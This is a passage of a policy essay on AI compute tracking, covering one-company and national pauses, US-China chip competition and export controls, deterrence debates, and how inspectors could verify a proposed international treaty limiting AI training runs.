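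*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. It finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay isn't longer because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These results agree with Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, and Lifland describes the waiting-period forecasts as the middle of wide ranges.

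Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He says continuing research will recover some of the delay, "but far from all" of it. This doesn't really contradict the forecast of 2 to 3 days, which is about when dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei is talking about Anthropic's next model and its place in the race. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead in six weeks, but dangerous capabilities might arrive hardly any later.

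This is a problem for chip tracking, because chip and power records show large pretraining runs better than any other part of AI development, yet postponing a run seems to achieve little while other research continues. The records would also reveal almost nothing about which model the researchers use to help write code.

The tools would be better suited to a different kind of pause, in which a government or company caps the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate such caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better. Cloud bills would show the total computing power. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a 20% cap would leave 14.4 million for that research. An auditor would then add up the job records to check that the company stayed under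 the cap. Deciding which jobs count would be hard, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

### A country that stops its own developers

A government can demand records that companies would otherwise have to volunteer. If the United States paused alone, its rules could cover most of the world's AI computing power. Officials could require developers to declare each large training run before it started, have cloud providers keep running totals of big customers' computing use, and send auditors to compare both with the job records.

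Very little of this tracking exists. If the US government ordered a pause this month, it would have to rely largely on the companies' word and on employees willing to report a breach.

It would also have to decide what to stop. A ban on the largest runs would be fairly easy to police, but it would have the same weakness as Anthropic's delay. Lifland wants to pause all AI research and development, which would include experiments on a few hundred chips. No registry could distinguish those from ordinary business computing, so inspectors would have to work inside the companies.

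Some developers would try to move their work abroad. A registry that covered exports would show an American company shipping chips to its own new site in Malaysia. It would not show the same company renting chips that were already there, which only the cloud provider would know about. The November rule on remote access makes sellers ask whether a data center has large Chinese customers, and Washington could make them ask about American customers in the same way. Britain or France would be in a much weaker position if it paused alone, because neither controls the supply of chips and both would need foreign providers to tell them what their developers were renting. Chip records would not help with researchers who took jobs abroad.

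Then there are the rivals. Satellite estimates can give a government a year or more of warning about large new data centers, but a rival could catch up without building anything. Epoch AI's middle estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger is 81,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of top speed they would need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{81{,}000 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

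or about 36 days for a run of 10^26 operations. Images would tell the pausing government roughly how fast its rival could train models at known sites, but not whether it was doing so.

### "We hold while you hold"

Anthropic has argued that a pause by one developer would achieve little because it would "change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider debate that is missing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes this statement secondhand, from another newsletter. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues, using rough odds, that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company that thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a hasty rival's.

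That is a good argument against stopping forever regardless of what others do, but a weaker one against a conditional pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, recounts that in November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised campaigners who want developers to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", though Alexander still supports a global pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that Alexander had picked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company stops on its own terms, moves its staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if the others don't follow.

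How much the company or country risks then depends on how quickly it notices. Suppose it starts with a lead of *L* months and its rival never slows down. It takes *d* months to find this out and *r* months to get its own work going again. The lead that remains is

$$L - d - r$$

If a company or country with a nine-month lead pauses, takes two months to notice that a rival is still advancing, and needs another month to restart, it keeps six months of its lead. If it takes eight months to notice, it has no lead left by the time it restarts. Amodei says American companies' lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a country could stay ahead after one such mistake if it found out soon enough. American companies are much closer to one another, so one that took even two months to notice could lose its lead.

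Tracking helps here to the extent that it shortens *d*, the delay before the pausing side learns that a rival has carried on. The surest sign is a better model on sale, but that comes only after training and testing, perhaps months after the rival went ahead. An informant or a cloud provider's customer records could reveal it much sooner. If American rivals had to declare runs in advance, and did so honestly, *d* would fall to days. That is a strong reason to have such a requirement even if nobody has yet decided to pause.

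According to Irving, a conditional pause requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and why, which companies seldom do. Better data would reduce this problem but not remove it. The pausing side could name its triggers beforehand, such as a rival's release of a model above a certain score, or a declared run above a certain size. Clear triggers make a false alarm less likely, but they also let a rival see how far it can go without setting them off.

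Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American development would resume "as slowly as possible without losing". This fallback would need better information than the pause itself. A government that pauses for a few months has to know roughly how far ahead it is, but staying just ahead requires constant, reliable information about the rival's progress. Satellite images and sales estimates, even combined, fall far short of providing that today.

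### Chips that arrive during a pause

Chips keep arriving during a pause in training. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has more than five times the computing power it had in November 2025. If its users had stopped all large runs since then, a run that would have taken 100 days at the start of the pause would now take about 19. Few sites grow so fast, but even a short pause makes later runs somewhat faster. If a developer's computing power doubles every year, it grows by about 8% in six weeks, which shortens a 90-day run to 83 days and recovers about one of the six weeks without any new ideas.

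In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call such a build-up an overhang and find one in almost every plan for slowing AI down, including OpenAI's proposed limits on how well models predict text. A company can use its chips for customers or safety work during the pause and switch them back afterwards, which would produce a sudden burst of progress. Researchers also build up a stock of better training methods that they haven't used, and a rival could get these within hours through a leak or theft.

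A pause could still be worthwhile. Larsen and colleagues argue that a pause does harm overall only if progress afterwards speeds up enough to outweigh the time gained, and that a government might keep the limits or lift them gradually.

A registry would help officials lift the limits gradually after a pause. It would list every chip delivered during the pause, so officials would know how large a jump in AI capability the new chips could allow. At Colossus 2, they could let developers restart training with about a fifth of the chips and raise the share each month, using job records to check compliance. The registry would not cover unused training methods, however, and these may account for more of the jump than the chips do.

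The stockpile also affects how a pause looks from abroad. If an American pause coincided with record chip deliveries, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States was preparing to speed up AI development afterward. Published totals would confirm their suspicion unless the government also slowed deliveries, which would be costly for Nvidia and for every company that needs chips for other purposes.

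### Who carries the burden

One objection to tracking is that it burdens only those who comply. This is largely right for a voluntary pause by one company. The company that pauses opens its job records and plans to auditors, while a rival that carries on reveals nothing. Anthropic needed no registry to begin its delay, and a compulsory one would take up its time and reduce its secrecy somewhat without slowing anyone else.

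The usual argument for tracking, that a country will find a pause harder to begin and keep up if it can't see its rivals' progress, is much stronger for a year-long pause than for a short one. Anthropic's example shows that it doesn't hold for short pauses, though Amodei did weigh the delay against the gap between developers. During a year-long pause, someone will claim every month that China is about to overtake, and a government with no estimate of its own will find it hard to answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei meets the China objection partly by saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take precautions. That lead is measurable and will need to be measured again as the pause goes on. Amodei also supports the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. If they reduced smuggling, they would slow one source of China's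 growth and let a pause last longer.

The objection also applies to some kinds of tracking more than others. Satellite surveys and the hunt for smuggled chips put hardly any burden on a developer that has paused. Inspecting its job records is intrusive, but it also helps the developer, because rivals are more likely to pause too if they can believe the pause is real.

For a company pausing alone, embedded evaluators and access to job records are more useful than all the other tools combined, and a chip registry hardly matters. For a country, I would put advance declarations of large runs first, with auditors who can check them, then reports from cloud providers at home and abroad. The registry becomes important mainly if the pause lasts long enough for chips to pile up. Location checks add little at home, where inspectors can visit the buildings. Satellite images are most useful for deciding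 how long the country can safely wait.

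## Does tracking help when the United States and China are racing?

In a race, neither country intends to stop. Each wants to know how far ahead or behind it is, and the United States also wants to keep China from getting its best chips. American chip tracking can help with both goals only as far as China's computing power depends on American chips and cloud companies.

### Huawei, Nvidia and the memory shortage

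The United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China, according to *America and China*, a November essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency. That fits Epoch AI's customs data, in which 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share of new computing power is still growing and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which uses the same data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

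Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips. Epoch AI's study of the company's plans estimates that it will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100s, Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% using the extremes of Epoch's ranges. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire also estimated about 4%, even though he assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026. He was arguing for export controls, so assuming a higher output for Huawei worked against his case.

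Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share of them this year. Of the 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will have Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower, ordinary memory, 430,000 will use the stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 will use memory smuggled this year.

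With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei would be much further behind. Epoch splits that gap into two parts, the amount of usable memory each company gets and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

$$\text{2026: } 73 \times 2.7 \approx 200 \qquad \text{2028: } 11 \times 9 \approx 100$$

The first number falls because China's memory makers are expanding quickly, and the second rises because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. By 2028 Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year using Chinese memory, or 1% of Nvidia's output. If it also smuggled in ten times that much memory, for more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output.

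These figures compare the chips' rated performance and probably overstate Huawei's position. Its software is less mature than Nvidia's, and when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site. But Huawei does better at linking large numbers of chips, and many tasks depend more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's 2028 output of chips using Chinese HBM would be about 3% of Nvidia's output.

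A register of finished AI chips would miss the smuggled memory. Epoch estimated the amount from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the estimate highly speculative. If the United States wants to know how many chips Huawei can make, it should count memory stacks as carefully as it counts Nvidia's processors.

### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents of AI computing power, including chips they rent abroad, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The estimate is from about April 2026.

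| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share | What American rules can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% | Restrict memory and chipmaking machines |
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% | Block or license further sales |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 16% | Catch later shipments |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% | Identify the customer or end the rental |

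A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. A reader pointed ChinaTalk to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 × 10^21 operations a second at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, that equals 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million, out of the 2.8 million, that ChinaTalk places inside China.

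The rented share is the least certain. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* takes what American providers own, subtracts what American developers rent, and gets a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range, which is a ceiling rather than a likely figure, would be three times ChinaTalk's total for everything China uses. Still, nobody outside the cloud companies can rule out a number well above a million.

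On ChinaTalk's middle figures, a cloud rule could therefore reach about a third of China's computing power. A chip registry could reach much less. It could not recall the 16% already smuggled in, but it could slow further smuggling, which is large compared with China's own production. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, more than half of what Huawei will produce in 2026.

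The share of China's AI computing power that American rules can affect is also shrinking. By Epoch AI's count, China now gets more AI computing power from Huawei than from Nvidia, at least on paper. If Huawei's whole 2026 output were added to ChinaTalk's count and nothing else changed, Chinese-made chips would make up 48% of the total and rented ones 28%. That overstates the shift, since rentals and smuggling have probably grown too, but the Chinese-made share is clearly rising.

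For training, American chips still matter more than their share suggests. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. Some companies planned to run finished models on Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. ChinaTalk doubts that chips rented abroad are much use for large training runs, because signals take time to travel to and from China. A reader objected, rightly, that this delay should hardly matter. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building.

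### Seven times the chips, three months ahead

China's best models are much closer to America's than you would expect from its stock of chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best models that anyone can download and finds when a proprietary model on public sale first reached the same score. On 3 December the leading downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

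The lag depends on the day of measurement. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the model on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until the next Chinese release cuts it. An average is more informative. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag of downloadable models since January at four months. Wang puts the lag for Chinese developers as a whole at six to nine months. His figure may be closer to the true gap because, as Raschka acknowledges, American companies often have better models in-house than on sale. But Chinese companies may also be holding back better models.

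Suppose a model's ability depended only on its training compute, and the leaders' compute grew by a factor *g* each year. A country whose developers had *R* times less would then be behind by

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

McGuire gives the growth rate since 2018 as 4.2 times a year. At that rate, a sevenfold gap would mean a lag of about 16 months. The actual lag is three to nine months, which is what one would expect if US developers used only 1.4 to 3 times as much compute as Chinese developers for their best models.

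A country's total number of chips is a poor guide to how much computing power one company puts into one model. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and a Chinese developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents could still do a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Moonshot had enough chips to train Kimi K3, and the shortage of chips didn't show in the model's test scores. But three days after unveiling it in July, the company stopped taking new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

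Followers also save work because researchers publish many of their methods and a rival's product shows which ideas succeeded. American developers have also accused Chinese ones of training on American models' answers. But copying can't be the whole explanation. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, credits Kimi K3 to steady work on data, algorithms and training tasks, and contrasts it with DeepSeek's R1, which got close to the frontier because DeepSeek moved quickly to a new method.

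Releasing a model for download also gets around China's shortage of chips, since companies elsewhere can run the model on their own chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's lead helps Chinese models spread. Even a perfect count of China's chips would therefore be a poor measure of how many people use Chinese AI.

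The compute gap could still matter a great deal later, even though the gap on today's tests is small. A company with seven times the chips can try more ideas at once and run more AI agents on its own research. As AI does more of that research, the company with more chips may also develop better methods.

### What stricter export controls would gain

The clearest benefit of tracking in a race is that it makes export controls harder to evade. As a rough estimate from the same formula, losing all its rented chips would delay China by about four months, since its total would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. If it lost the smuggled chips as well, the delay would be about six months. These estimates are generous, because the formula also overstates the present gap and China would keep the chips it has already smuggled in. Moonshot is more pessimistic and expects that losing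 all its overseas chips would at least double the time between its major releases.

Licensing decisions can give China more computing power than any chip registry could keep out. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. McGuire calculated the effect of selling 3 million of them in 2026. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these sales would have more than doubled China's computing power by ChinaTalk's count. They would also have added more than four times as much as Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the computing power smuggled in by the end of 2025.

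Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes Washington as torn between bargaining with China over chip export controls and enforcing them strictly, and says a middle path is more likely. Tracking is most useful under strict enforcement. If the government uses chips as a bargaining chip instead, a registry will mainly record the chips it has let China have.

### The missile gap

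Tracking could also give each side a more accurate picture of the other. The best-known precedent is the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans feared that it was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. In 1958, US intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles in 1961 or 1962. Air Force officers and senators used such figures to demand more money for missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

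American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite mission covered more Soviet territory than all the flights combined. By September 1961 analysts had seen enough to conclude that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, which meant the missile gap was in America's favour.

Something similar has happened with Huawei. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "right behind us", as Blablová and Rahman report. McGuire writes that fear of Huawei helped persuade the administration to allow the H200 sales. Nvidia, like the Air Force, stood to gain from the fear, because it wanted to sell to China. Counts of Huawei's chips and the modest computing power of its campus at Horinger suggest that the fear was exaggerated.

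But Americans feared the missile launchers themselves, whereas chips are only an ingredient of AI. An analyst who concluded from chip counts that China was 16 months behind would have been badly wrong about Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that computing power should be the main measure of the competition, but also warns against "legibility theater", in which analysts measure whatever is easy to count. To avoid that, a government needs to test its rival's models as well as count its chips. Testing Chinese models is unusually easy because Chinese companies publish them.

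The true picture also did less to calm the arms race than one might hope. The Kennedy administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. An accurate count can alarm the weaker side even if it reassures the stronger one. In October 1961 a deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly told the Soviet Union that America knew it was ahead. A year later Soviet missiles were in Cuba, and many historians think the Soviet Union put them there partly to make up for this exposed weakness.

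### Does a known lead buy time for safety?

A country that knows how far ahead it is could in theory use part of its lead to work on safety and still win the race. Better tracking would make that decision less risky, and stricter controls might lengthen the lead.

American developers are too close to one another for any one of them to use the country's lead over China to take more time on safety. Only the government, or an agreement among the companies, could make that possible. Without either, the companies will probably use up the lead racing one another.

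There is also a theoretical reason for caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can give up safety to gain speed. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety it gave up. In the model, the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's abilities. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but one that knows a rival is close behind has a strong incentive to give up safety. On average, the added risk in close races outweighs the risk avoided when one team is far ahead.

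The model is very simple, and real governments guess when they lack information, as the Americans did in 1958. Still, it suggests that the effect of tracking depends on what it finds. News that China has a seventh of America's chips ought to make Americans less frantic, but they could become more frantic on hearing that Kimi is 93 days behind, which is easier for a newspaper to report.

### Maps as target lists

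A state that knows where its rival's data centers are also knows where to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on power plants or data centers, and bomb the buildings as a last resort. The three argue that expecting this response should deter every state from trying to race far ahead.

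Such a threat depends on tracking, because a state has to find the important sites, judge when a project has become dangerous, and act before it succeeds. Satellite images can reveal the large sites, but they don't show what the chips are computing, so they can't show when a project has become dangerous.

Critics have focused on this. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that a rival could miss a real breakthrough or see one that isn't there, and that counts of chips and buildings are a poor guide to whether one has happened. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. The threat of mutual destruction deters because each side can retaliate after it has been hit, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, in peacetime, against a nuclear-armed country, on evidence that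 may be wrong.

The missile gap shows how quickly a country can use reassuring intelligence about a rival to plan an attack. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, White House and Pentagon officials studied a limited nuclear first strike on the Soviet Union. It looked feasible partly because new intelligence had shown how few missiles the Soviets had, as Fred Kaplan recounts in *JFK's First-Strike Plan* (2001). Kennedy didn't adopt the plan. Like those early missiles, today's data centers are few, large, easy to see and hard to protect.

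If governments took MAIM seriously, they would have good reason to hide or scatter their data centers, which would make tracking less reliable for everyone. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to build large data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to be more open about what they are doing. Both would help, but it is hard to ask a state to be more open when its rival has explained how it would choose what to attack.

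A chip registry would add little about large buildings to such a target list, because satellites can already see them. It would add more about small sites, which satellites miss, so the registry's managers would have to guard those entries most carefully.

### China's response

China treats American chip tracking as a threat. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, and the regulator published no evidence. A chip can report its location without including any means of remote control, but a Chinese buyer would have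 to trust an American company that none was included.

China restricted imports of the H20 just after Washington allowed sales to resume, Epoch AI notes. According to AI Central, a newsletter, the United States required that H200s sold to China stay there, while China told its companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their overseas operations and told customs officers to block the H200. In April 2026 the American commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. McGuire had thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but after so many months without a sale, it looks more like a decision to do without these chips.

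China has meanwhile pushed its companies towards home-made chips. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that these will take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market this year. That share is due more to barriers against foreign chips than to a plentiful supply of Chinese ones, since Huawei still can't get enough memory. Tracking was one reason for the push, though probably a minor one compared with the export controls. But it gave Chinese officials an argument their own companies could understand, which was that a chip that reports to an American server is a risk, however fast it is.

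China's refusal of H200s is partly a success for the United States, because China loses computing power that Huawei can't yet replace. But American officials also know less about China's chips, because they can't ask Huawei for its sales records as they can ask Nvidia.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through a website or app, and exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). These registrations will give Beijing a record of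 which Chinese AI technology goes where, much as a chip registry would for Washington. If the controls lead Moonshot and others to stop publishing their best models, Americans will lose their easiest way to measure the gap.

### Tools for one side and for both

Location checks, a chip registry and the rule on remote access help only the United States. They can slow smuggling and show who rents American chips, which is reason enough to have them in a race, but they are unlikely to make China feel safer. The rule on remote access deserves priority, because rented chips are probably China's largest source of computing power and a cloud company can cut off access immediately. Reports of training runs help neither country against the other as long as each government keeps its developers' reports to itself.

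Satellite surveys are the tool most likely to steady both countries, because neither has to trust the other's records and a research group such as Epoch AI can publish the results for both to read. The surveys would be most useful as regular estimates of each country's total computing power, with honest ranges. Tests of the latest models should appear alongside them so that nobody mistakes a lead in chips for a lead in ability. The American government could start by publishing its own estimate of China's total, including memory production. Correcting the 1958 estimate of Soviet missiles took three years and a new kind of satellite, and by then politicians had fought an election over it.

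## Could tracking verify an international agreement to limit AI?

In a race, American and Chinese officials have to count each other's chips from outside. If the two countries agreed to limit AI, each would let the other's inspectors into its data centers, but officials would have to show that almost none of the rival's chips were being used for something forbidden, which is harder than counting them.

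Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to prevent the creation of AI far more intelligent than people until someone can make it safe, have drafted such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The governing council would start with only the United States and China. Other countries would have to join eventually, because if only those two halted, a developer elsewhere might catch up within a couple of years.

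### Limits on training

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Meta used 38 times as much for Llama 3.1 in 2024, so the ban would stop every leading developer. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would first submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. Two inspectors at the site, one American and one Chinese, would then have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

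A separate limit of 10^23 covers further training of models that already exist. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24, and anyone could download many of them. Governments could not recall those models, but they could stop people from improving them much by enforcing this limit.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and developers can train more capable models with the same compute each year. Low limits leave a margin for error, but they make cheating much easier to hide.

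### Finding and registering the chips

Any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can visit. A company could keep two eight-chip H100 servers in its office but would have to declare a third. Using fast 8-bit arithmetic, sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. At the speed Meta achieved with 16-bit arithmetic, 10^24 operations would take five years.

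Within 120 days, each government would give the agreement's technical body a register of these chips, listing their locations, types, serial numbers and connections to one another. The government would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had overseen its destruction. The American Chip Security Act would provide much less information, since it leaves out chips in the United States.

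An appendix gives a schedule that starts with the largest clusters:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to do 10^24 operations | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

For most cluster sizes, though not the largest, the deadline falls just before a cluster could finish a banned run. Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could on paper do 10^24 operations in half an hour, so inspectors would have to be on site when the agreement took effect. The schedule also allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which conflicts with the article's 120 days. Two years is more realistic, because Scher and colleagues expect clusters of that size to be hard to find.

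A government that suspected a hidden site could request a "challenge inspection". The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials could watch it and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

But the draft requires the whole council to agree to each inspection, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the article is modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Because the draft's council has only two members, a safer rule would let either one order an inspection alone, within the yearly limit.

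### Telling a permitted job from a banned one

Under the draft, companies could keep running existing models for their customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish that from training on the same chips.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed the first detailed design for checking training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises it. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's parameters and computes a hash of it. Inspectors later collect the hashes from a sample of chips. The developer gives the inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors repeat parts of it on computers that both sides trust. If the developer has described the run honestly, the repeated parts should produce nearly the same parameters as the snapshots.

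This is a good test of a declared run, but nobody has yet proved it secure. A developer might construct a false record that passes, and Shavit left a provably secure version for future work.

The test also can't show that the chips did nothing else. To show that, inspectors would have to account for all the computing at a site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests sensors that record the chips' power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would look for declared jobs that ran suspiciously slowly and for chips that used more power than their jobs needed.

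Such measurements have a margin of error, which matters at a large site. If inspectors could account for 99% of the computing at Colossus 2, the other 1% could still do 10^24 operations in two days. Sensors could reveal a secret run that used a third of the site's computing, but not one that used only 1%.

Inspectors could instead make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. If each chip writes 1,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes per token, the group needs to send out only half a megabyte a second. To train a model the size of Llama 3.1 with other groups, it would have to exchange about 810 gigabytes at each step, which would take 18 days over a link of that speed. Low-communication training, in which distant groups of chips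 exchange data only now and then, can cut the traffic a hundredfold, but each exchange would still take more than four hours.

This method needs no access to anyone's code, and engineers could probably build it by adapting existing equipment. The groups would have to be smaller to enforce MIRI's limit, though, because 128 H100s working alone, at the speed Meta achieved, could reach 10^24 operations in about seven and a half months.

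Software can also guess what a chip is doing from its power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that such software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the operators in those tests weren't trying to deceive anyone, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who were.

Two newer practices blur the distinction between training and inference, which means running a model after its training. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing answers, which looks like inference, but the draft counts the whole process as training. An existing model can also help design a better one without any training. Scher and colleagues wrote that models in August 2025 did not obviously seem good enough at research for this to matter much. That assumption is now out of date, because Anthropic has begun to delay the use of each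 new frontier model for this purpose. To detect this, inspectors would have to know what people were asking the models to do, which is far more intrusive than measuring power.

If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is being used for, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off. That is expensive, but inspectors could confirm the shutdown with a power meter and a visit.

### Six layers of checks

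Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to establish that declared jobs took place as described, that those jobs followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no large undeclared clusters. A party that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation at three of them and 40% at the fourth, their chance of catching that party would be about 40%.

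Their answer is to cover all four tasks several times over, with six "layers" that fail for different reasons:

| Layer | What it would provide | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and models used | Early versions exist | Owners may be able to hack their own chips |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | Needs engineering | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
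| Power and other sensors | An estimate of total computing | Needs research on the analysis | Margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon | Depends on a few people's courage |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepts, informants, hacking | In use | Other countries can't check it |

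If each of the last three layers had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and the layers were independent, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because a government that used a small, carefully chosen team would weaken all three. Large AI projects have so far needed many people. Meta credited 529 contributors to Llama 3, and OpenAI credited 287 to GPT-4. But Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink the teams, leaving fewer potential informants.

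Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Of the six that would form the core of a treaty, inspections and controls on the chip supply chain are ready or nearly so. The other four still need research: counting operations inside the chip, proof of training similar to Shavit's, tamper-proof companion processors that record a chip's work, and built-in off-switches. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for developing mechanisms inside chips, plus four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in 2026, that point would come sometime between about 2031 and 2034.

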